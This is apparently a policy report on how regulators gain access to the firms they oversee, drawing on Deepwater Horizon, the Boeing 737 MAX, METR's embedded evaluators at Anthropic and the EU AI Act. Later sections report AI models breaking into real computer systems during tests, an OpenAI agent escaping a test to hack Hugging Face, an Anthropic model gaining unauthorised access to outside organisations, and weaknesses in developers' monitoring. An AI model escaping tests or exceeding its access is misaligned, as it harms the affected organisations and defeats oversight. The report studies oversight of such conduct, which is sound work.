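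There was plenty of evidence that the MMS was too close to the industry. Interior's inspector general had reported that some MMS staff accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with their employees. The industry also wrote some of the rules. *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*, a news story republished by SEJ, an association of environmental journalists, describes a rule on controlling undersea pressure that the MMS finalised two weeks after the blowout. The text came from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, and the MMS had adopted the group's language dozens of times before. The only two public comments on the rule, from BP and an industry committee, were favourable.

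The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) argues that companies had long exploited a weak regulator. A law journal article, *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, goes further and blames the 1982 decision to put revenue and oversight in one agency. On this view, a disaster was bound to happen eventually because people who had to bring in money could not also be strict about safety.

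Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees. His *Captured by Disaster?* (2014) reconsiders an agency that looked like a textbook case of capture. According to a summary of his argument in The Regulatory Review, *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), most of the scandalous behaviour took place in the unit that collected revenue. That unit did different work from the regulatory offices and was in a different part of the country, so its misconduct is poor evidence about the people who inspected rigs.

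Carrigan also looked at Congress's complaints. If collecting revenue had been undermining safety, congressional oversight would probably have revealed the problem. But for years members of Congress had focused on whether the MMS collected enough money and paid little critical attention to how it regulated.

The point about the separate offices is strong, because it means that the MMS already separated revenue from safety internally and that the best-known evidence of capture came from the revenue side. The point about Congress is weaker, because people who are not looking for a safety problem are unlikely to find one. It may instead show that politicians cared more about money and oil than about safety, which would have put pressure on any regulator, whether or not it also collected revenue.

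*Why Agencies Fail*, a political science blog post, supports this explanation. It argues that the MMS sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. This fits Stigler's theory of regulation. If the politicians in charge want more drilling, they will make the same demand of a separate safety agency.

Borrowing rules from the trade group does not fully fit either side's account. It is evidence of industry influence on safety regulation itself, which Carrigan's point about the revenue unit does not address. But a regulator that collected no revenue might borrow the same rules if it lacked engineers who could write better ones. AISI and CAISI face a milder version of this problem whenever developers know more than the testers about how a model works.

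### Fifteen years apart

Interior began to break up the MMS in May 2010, within weeks of the explosion. It first moved revenue collection out of the agency, then separated leasing from safety in 2011.

| From | Leasing | Safety inspections | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | MMS | MMS | MMS |
| 2010 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement | The same bureau | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
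| 2011 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that separation did not solve the regulators' staffing and oversight problems. It reported in 2014 that the Interior Department still had trouble hiring and keeping oil and gas specialists, mainly because companies paid more and government hiring was slow. In 2016 it found that the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement had restructured without fixing long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement.

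Neither hiring problem depended on which bureau an engineer worked for, just as AISI's special pay did not depend on the technology department. GAO's findings give reformers reason to doubt that a new structure will produce a capable regulator, but they do not show that separation drove specialists away.

In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would reunite offshore leasing and safety, which were handled by two bureaus. *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* gives better coordination and efficiency as the aims. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order to merge them on 10 July. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger on the grounds that the bureaus had duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff, and shared offices in several cities. The order also says that the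 merger will help the administration pursue "energy dominance". Revenue collection stays separate, to avoid the conflict that most worried the reformers of 2010.

The order is close to Carrigan's position on the causes of the 2010 disaster. It states that reviews blamed operational failures by companies, not the organisation of the MMS. The environmental group NRDC disagrees in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, which says the independent commission on the spill found that keeping leasing and safety together had created dangerous conflicts of interest.

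The spill commission called a "failure of industry management" the root cause, but a safety regulator is supposed to catch companies' mistakes. The MMS could therefore have been poorly designed to stop the errors, even though BP and its contractors made them.

Former investigators of offshore regulation have warned that the merger could harm safety oversight, as Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. Democrats in Congress asked GAO to examine whether Interior was removing a "firewall" between development and safety. They also objected that the administration wanted to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20% while making the new bureau responsible for leasing critical minerals too, according to E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. The staff cut could matter more than the merger, because the department carries out more than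 12,000 offshore inspections a year and these will still be needed under the new bureau.

It is too early to judge the results of the merger. The existing safety rules remain in force, and the new agency's director has nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on its inspections. In August Interior proposed easing safety requirements for drilling in the Arctic, but this may not be a result of the merger. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, notes that the Trump administration had tried this once before. Leasing and safety were in separate bureaus then, so the separation had not prevented the attempt.

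### What the power to refuse changes

The NRC and the offshore bureaus could be separated from promotion without losing information because the law still entitled them to it. A utility that disliked the NRC still had to submit its safety analysis to run a reactor. If AISI annoyed a developer by becoming more distant, the developer could lawfully withhold its next model. That utilities kept sending documents to the NRC after 1975 is therefore no reason to expect developers to keep sharing models with a more insulated AISI.

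Statutory power would remove much of that risk, but it brings licensing pressure that the institutes have so far largely escaped. Around 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff were "all but overwhelmed" by applications, and utilities facing power shortages wanted faster decisions. Nearly a decade later the Kemeny commission found the NRC preoccupied with licensing. If Parliament gave AISI the veto that a peer asked for in June 2026, every developer with a finished model would be waiting for its decision, and its testers would have less time for dangers they need not examine for any single launch.

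## Aviation safety and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether American aircraft are safe to fly. In 1996 Congress changed the law to remove most of the FAA's formal duty to promote the industry, but it did not split the agency, as it had split the one that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The FAA still relied on manufacturers' own engineers for much of the work of approving aircraft, and it approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

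### A double duty, partly repealed

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the FAA to regulate aviation for safety and to promote its growth. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* that critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and that the transport secretary asked Congress to reconsider the two duties.

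That October, the U.S. Congress passed a law with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". The section made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce. It also deleted "promoting" from a list of the FAA's aims but kept "encouraging". The House had wanted to remove promotional language from a second passage too, but the final law followed the Senate's milder version, so the FAA still had to encourage the development of civil aviation as well as its safety.

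In the joint report that the U.S. Congress published with the bill, the negotiators wrote that they did not intend it to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions" that promotion might conflict with safety.

The same law did more to separate the FAA from politicians. The FAA remained part of the Department of Transportation but gained more control over its rules, staff and purchasing, with less oversight from the department. Its head already served a fixed five-year term. The law did not move the FAA further from the companies, though, because it also created an advisory council to give the FAA's head the views of the aviation industry and others.

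Another section let the FAA keep safety information secret if people had provided it voluntarily and publication would discourage them from providing more. Although the FAA could refuse to approve an aircraft, it still depended partly on people being open with it.

### Company employees who act for the government

An American manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for the design of an aircraft and then for each finished aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains how the FAA shares this work with the companies it regulates:

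1. Congress allows the FAA to delegate some certification work to qualified people outside government.
2. Under a scheme that began in 2005, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to do some of the work.
3. The manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, known as authorised representatives. They judge whether the company's designs and systems meet the FAA's rules, and they should act for the FAA when they do so.
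4. FAA staff oversee the unit. Boeing has an FAA office to itself, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office.

Boeing continues to employ these representatives while they check its work, so they have ties to the company without having moved between regulator and industry. While Boeing was developing the MAX, the head of the unit was also one of its vice presidents.

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do it too. A manufacturer's engineers know its products best, and the FAA has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. Cost is another reason. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself, according to rdnewsnow. That is $180,000 per new employee, which is plausible. But the estimate covers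 every company and every delegated task, so taking back only the most safety-critical decisions would cost less.

### What Boeing's representatives knew

The MAX was the twelfth variation on a design that the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of training their pilots in simulators. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

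MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. On both flights that crashed, this sensor gave false readings. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, six minutes after take-off.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months, collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews. It found four occasions when Boeing's representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests.

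| What representatives knew | What they did with it |
|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds | Four representatives knew of the result. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
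| By 2016 there were doubts about how MCAS would respond to a faulty sensor, and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly | A representative raised these doubts inside Boeing, which did not deal with them properly. The representative did not tell the FAA |
| In 2017 and 2018 Boeing delivered aircraft knowing that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work | A representative knew and did not tell the FAA |

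In 2016, more than two years before the first crash, a representative had identified the two problems that contributed most to both crashes. Delegation had therefore given the FAA a capable engineer in the right place, but the warning reached only Boeing's managers. Representatives who kept quiet were not always breaking a rule, because the FAA did not require them to pass on all important information. Boeing had no duty to report the simulator result either.

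The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but some of its officials had an outdated idea of what it could do. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's tail further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

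The FAA was partly at fault. The committee found that the FAA offices responsible for certifying the MAX communicated poorly with each other and that the agency asked Boeing too few questions.

Representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, two years before the first crash, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Because of the survey's timing, hindsight about the crashes cannot explain these answers.

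### Specialists overruled

The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. One dispute was over the rudder cables on the MAX, and another was over lightning protection on the 787. In both, the experts thought Boeing's approach was potentially unsafe and broke FAA rules. Neither dispute was about MCAS, so they do not explain the crashes, but they show that an agency's managers can ignore experts who find a problem.

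Managers also granted Boeing an exception on cockpit warnings. Most newly designed airliners since 1982 have had a system that helps pilots decide which of several alarms to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting it to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA accepted this. The committee thought the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion on both flights.

In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% said the agency delegated too much. Among staff in the certification service, 54% objected to how it delegated, and 56% said outside influence was affecting safety. The staff already knew about the crashes by then, so this is weaker evidence than Boeing's 2016 survey.

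The committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". The treatment of the specialists supports that explanation, but the plan to play down MCAS fits it less well. Boeing's staff expected the FAA to demand more checks and training if it thought MCAS was new. They would have had no reason to disguise MCAS from a fully captured regulator. FlightGlobal reports that in a 2021 settlement Boeing accepted a statement that its employees had "deceived the FAA" about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Boeing later pleaded not guilty to charges of defrauding the agency.

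The FAA had already tried a conflict-of-interest rule. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, which it settled in an agreement that took effect in January 2016. Boeing paid $12 million, and the agreement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit from advocating for the company. This rule did not cover the ordinary representatives who knew about MCAS. The payment was also small for a company whose gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion.

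Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But many of the report's findings about the representatives come from Boeing's own emails, minutes and survey. FreightWaves' *Senators blast FAA ‘stonewalling’ 737 MAX investigation* reports that Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, also acknowledged that both the agency and Boeing had made mistakes.

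### The defence of delegation and the reforms of 2020

Anyone who blames delegation for the crashes has to explain why it seemed to work for so long. Elwell told senators that delegation had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs for decades". Congressional Digest's *Airline Safety* (2019) quotes him as saying that some version of the certification process had "served us well". The House committee itself wrote of significant advances in aviation safety over the previous two decades.

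But the record does not show that delegation caused the improvement. Better accident investigation, pilot training and equipment could also have made flying safer. And the 2005 scheme gave manufacturers more authority than before, so the earlier decades are evidence for a more limited kind of delegation.

The representatives' warnings are a better argument for keeping it. Government engineers who knew the MAX less well might never have thought to ask what would happen if one sensor failed. On this view, the FAA needed a way to hear what the company's engineers knew, and would have learned even less without them.

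Congress largely took this approach in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it can penalise managers who interfere with their work. Before it delegates certain decisions about critical systems, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond, which evidence such as a ten-second reaction in a simulator could disprove.

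The FAA still needed its own experts after the reforms. At a Senate hearing in March 2023, acting FAA head Billy Nolen described adding staff to oversee Boeing, according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Safety, Aircraft Certification Focus of Senate Hearing*. FlightGlobal reports that a senator pressed Nolen on whether the agency was hiring and training people who could oversee complex technical systems.

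### What Boeing had regained by 2026

After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly and are the last step before delivery. In 2022, the FAA also took over issuing certificates for the 787 because of production quality problems.

Government inspectors were making the final check on every new MAX when a panel flew off a nearly new one during an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Moving that check into government had not been enough to catch a fault from earlier in production. The FAA then limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build, put more inspectors in its factories and commissioned an independent analysis of possible reforms to delegation, according to testimony published by the U.S. Department of Transportation.

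Boeing regained its authority in stages. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation to do delegated work for another three years. That September the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing them for all new aircraft of both types. By then the limit on MAX production had risen from 38 to 47 a month (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

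This authority covers individual aircraft built to an approved design. It does not let Boeing approve the design itself, as Airways Magazine points out, and MCAS was a design problem. Airways Magazine's *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification* reports that two newer models, the 737-10 and the 777-9, needed further approval work in autumn 2026.

The alternating weeks let the FAA compare two sets of inspectors checking aircraft from the same production system. The FAA says their findings were similar, which suggests that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the government's. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them, the announcement contains no figures, and both sets of inspectors could have missed the same faults. An AI safety institute could use a stricter version of this method by repeating a random sample of a developer's tests, without telling the developer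 which ones, before relying on the results.

### Closeness without candour

The FAA had much stronger powers than AISI or CAISI. Boeing could not sell the MAX without its approval, and the FAA could ground the aircraft, as it did three days after the second crash. It also had people inside the company who understood the design. It still did not learn some of the most important facts, because the people who knew them worked for Boeing and the FAA did not know what to ask.

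AISI is better placed in one respect, because its testers work for the government and can report their findings without risking a career at the developer. But the developer's own engineers, who know things that tests do not reveal, are in much the same position as Boeing's representatives. Friendly relations with AISI might make them more willing to speak, but would not protect them from a manager who wanted to launch on time.

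Moving an institute out of a growth ministry would not protect them either. The 1996 change gave the FAA a clearer duty to put safety first, but it added no engineers and did not require Boeing's staff to report their doubts. The 2020 reforms addressed this problem more directly by requiring disclosure and penalizing interference, without ending the FAA's close work with manufacturers.

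## Access given to independent evaluators: METR

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that studies advanced AI, workspace in its offices and access close to that of its own employees. They work inside the company they assess, as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA did, but Anthropic does not employ them. METR has no role in attracting investment, awarding public contracts or regulating companies. Its access suggests that developers do not share their secrets only with bodies close to industrial strategy.

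### Who pays METR

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It has taken no money from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* says it also cannot accept gifts made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

That rule used to be looser. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Developers have continued to let METR into their offices since it tightened the rule.

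Developers still give METR free use of their models, which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. METR calls the amount of free use "significant", so its costs would rise if a developer stopped providing it.

METR also has some ties to governments. AISI is one of its donors, and METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. These ties concern safety rather than growth, so METR is a fair test of whether access requires a role in industrial policy. It is a weaker test of whether access requires any connection with government.

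METR competes for the same specialists as AISI. Barnes wrote that finding excellent researchers and engineers was the main limit on METR's work, and that fundraising limited hiring because pay at AI companies had soared. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, while AISI has more than 100.

### How METR negotiates access

METR agrees terms with each developer, and the terms have varied between projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the dangers from AI agents that developers use internally. Each company could withdraw at any point, for any reason, and could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without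 a specific note. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but METR did not ask for their approval.

Developers also need to trust METR with confidential information, which METR (2026) sorts into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

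Five months after the second incident, Anthropic deepened METR's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish some information because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore lets outsiders see this information and publish their conclusions. This fits the reputation explanation for access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's free use of models and its workspace and equipment at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with the condition about dependence.

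Government pressure may have helped evaluators gain access. In late September Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised evaluators employee-like access earlier that month, and METR was working with the company before then. For a review published in March, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models.

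Amodei made the promise within weeks of Anthropic launching Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. This shows that a developer could offer a nonprofit deeper access while a government institute with direct lines to the prime minister lacked a model it wanted. The promise is not evidence that METR received Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has given METR access, letting it examine the company's internal monitoring of AI agents for three weeks. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported the weaknesses that METR made public.

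### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The conclusion rests on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much serious harm unnoticed. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the harms.

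*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section's argument for METR. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have employee-like access, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced that arrangement. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one.

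They thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards or on Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. This makes their agreement less reassuring, because limited ability, unlike the other protections, weakens with each new model. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

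The unpublished examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and METR could say so without revealing the examples. This partly remedies the selective disclosure that Milgrom described.

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they changed some wording and points of method during Anthropic's checks, but none of their conclusions. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

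These reviews are good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism. But when the company can veto publication, the public sees only the reviews it allows and might never learn that it blocked one. Reviewers who know about the veto may also soften a draft before the company reads it.

### Deeper access, more redactions

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the new terms removed the veto. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first results came out on 5 November.

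For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

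METR published this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic. That is stronger evidence of independence than AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which largely confirmed what Anthropic had already announced. But METR and Anthropic's leaders both warn that people could lose control of AI, so METR was being blunt about a danger that Anthropic already took seriously. Publishing a finding that Anthropic thought misguided would be a harder test of METR's independence.

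METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to competitors, but outsiders cannot check whether it explains every redaction. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

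Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it. That requires a lot of trust, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to conclude from it.

In October METR's reviewers saw one internal document and published everything they wrote about it, while in November their colleagues saw far more but could publish much less of what mattered. The difference is partly due to the subject, because trade secrets about research are more sensitive than an argument about safety. But it also suggests that an institute with deeper access may have to accept tighter limits on what it publishes, wherever it sits in government.

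### What developers still control

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators he promised with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic chooses its evaluators, agrees the scope of their work and can end the arrangement. METR resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's third party, but it has no right to take the firm to court.

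Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers discount a biased judgement, but it does little about the kind of shared outlook that the Three Mile Island inquiry found among nuclear regulators and the industry.

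METR is therefore distant from industrial policy but close to developers. Its example shows that a testing body can get access without being close to industrial policy, but not that it could do so without being close to developers. METR's long dealings with these companies may be part of the reason they trust it.

### METR beside the government institutes

| | METR | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
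| Depth | Internal documents, data and tools at Anthropic | Early models, sometimes without safeguards, but apparently little detail on training | Models with safeguards reduced or removed, and tests in classified settings |
| Timing | Reviews of July's models appeared in October and November | Often before release, with a gap in September 2026 | Before and after release |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic can redact the evidence | Publishes some results and withholds others for security or commercial reasons | White House officials paused its public reports in June |
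| Route to ministers | None guaranteed | Direct | Informal, through the White House |

METR seems to see more of how Anthropic works than AISI does, but AISI's tests often come early enough for a developer to fix a weakness before launch. METR's published reviews came at least three months after the date they assessed. METR also has no classified knowledge, so it cannot replace a government institute on questions such as whether a model reveals secrets about weapons.

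METR's influence on ministers depends on other people. The November findings reached Burnham because Liam Byrne raised them at a committee hearing, and Anthropic then wrote to the committee about them. AISI could write to the prime minister directly. But being outside government also helped METR, which kept publishing about American developers after White House officials had told CAISI to stop.

Anthropic also found a gap in its own checks by accident while preparing to share transcripts with METR, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the search had missed, and it contained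 a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Choosing and paying evaluators at arm's length

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want to keep private evaluators but stop developers from choosing them. Their paper for the Federation of American Scientists, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each developer, so auditors would have less reason to please developers in the hope of more work. Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president.

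The same decisions could weaken the clearinghouse. It would have direct government oversight, so a president who disliked an auditor's findings might put pressure on the officials who accredit auditors. Neutral assignment would also lose some of the familiarity that may help METR, since a developer might tell less to an auditor it had not chosen. That loss may be worth accepting, but we cannot tell from METR's record how large it would be.

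Accreditation also needs agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that they exist yet. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. AI evaluators often have to rely on judgement because they lack the kind of established rules that accountants use to check a company's books. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. A clearinghouse that accredited auditors too early might give official approval to methods that do not work.

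Independent funding would not determine which evaluators get access to models, either. If the clearinghouse remained optional, a developer that expected a bad report could decline to join.

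## Access required by law: the EU AI Act and the UK proposals

METR, AISI and CAISI all test models that developers have chosen to share with them. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents about advanced AI models and access to the models themselves. A committee of British MPs wants UK law to provide similar powers, but the minister responsible for AISI argues that skilled testers have achieved more than any statute. If legal power can replace goodwill, a safety institute could stay independent of developers without losing access to their models.

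### How the EU can demand a model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. These companies generally have to document how they trained and tested a model. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", they must also assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains. The Commission and its AI Office can now proceed as follows:

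1. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", in which it discusses the problem with the developer.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is complying. It has to give its reasons and a deadline.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It needs one of two grounds: the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from an independent scientific panel. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the tests.
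4. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access or supplying misleading information is enough to earn a fine.

A developer with European customers cannot lawfully ignore these demands, although it could ignore a request from AISI. But Article 92 is mainly for investigations. The AI Office can ask for a model only if it finds the developer's paperwork inadequate or is investigating a systemic risk, whereas AISI tries to test leading models routinely.

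It is also unclear how far the powers apply before a model's release, when testing is most useful. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that suggests otherwise, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a release. Both may be right if the exemption covers a developer's own experiments but not a model it is about to launch. Even so, a developer could cite the exemption to contest an evaluation in court, and the case would probably last longer than the few weeks between finishing a model and selling it.

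The AI Office's powers also depend on a model being offered in the EU. A dangerous model that its developer limits to a few American partners may fall outside those powers, although testers most want to see models of this kind. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission would not tell journalists which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

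### Questions but no inspections

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes supervision before that month as very cooperative. In the new requests, the office assumed that companies had their documents ready and asked extra questions of those whose models pose systemic risk.

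That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, and then formally requested information about the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them.

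In the autumn the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office could insist on more than OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to disclose, which is an advantage over the British system. But outsiders do not know how fully the companies replied. The later questions may mean that the first answers lacked detail, or only that the Commission had learned of further incidents.

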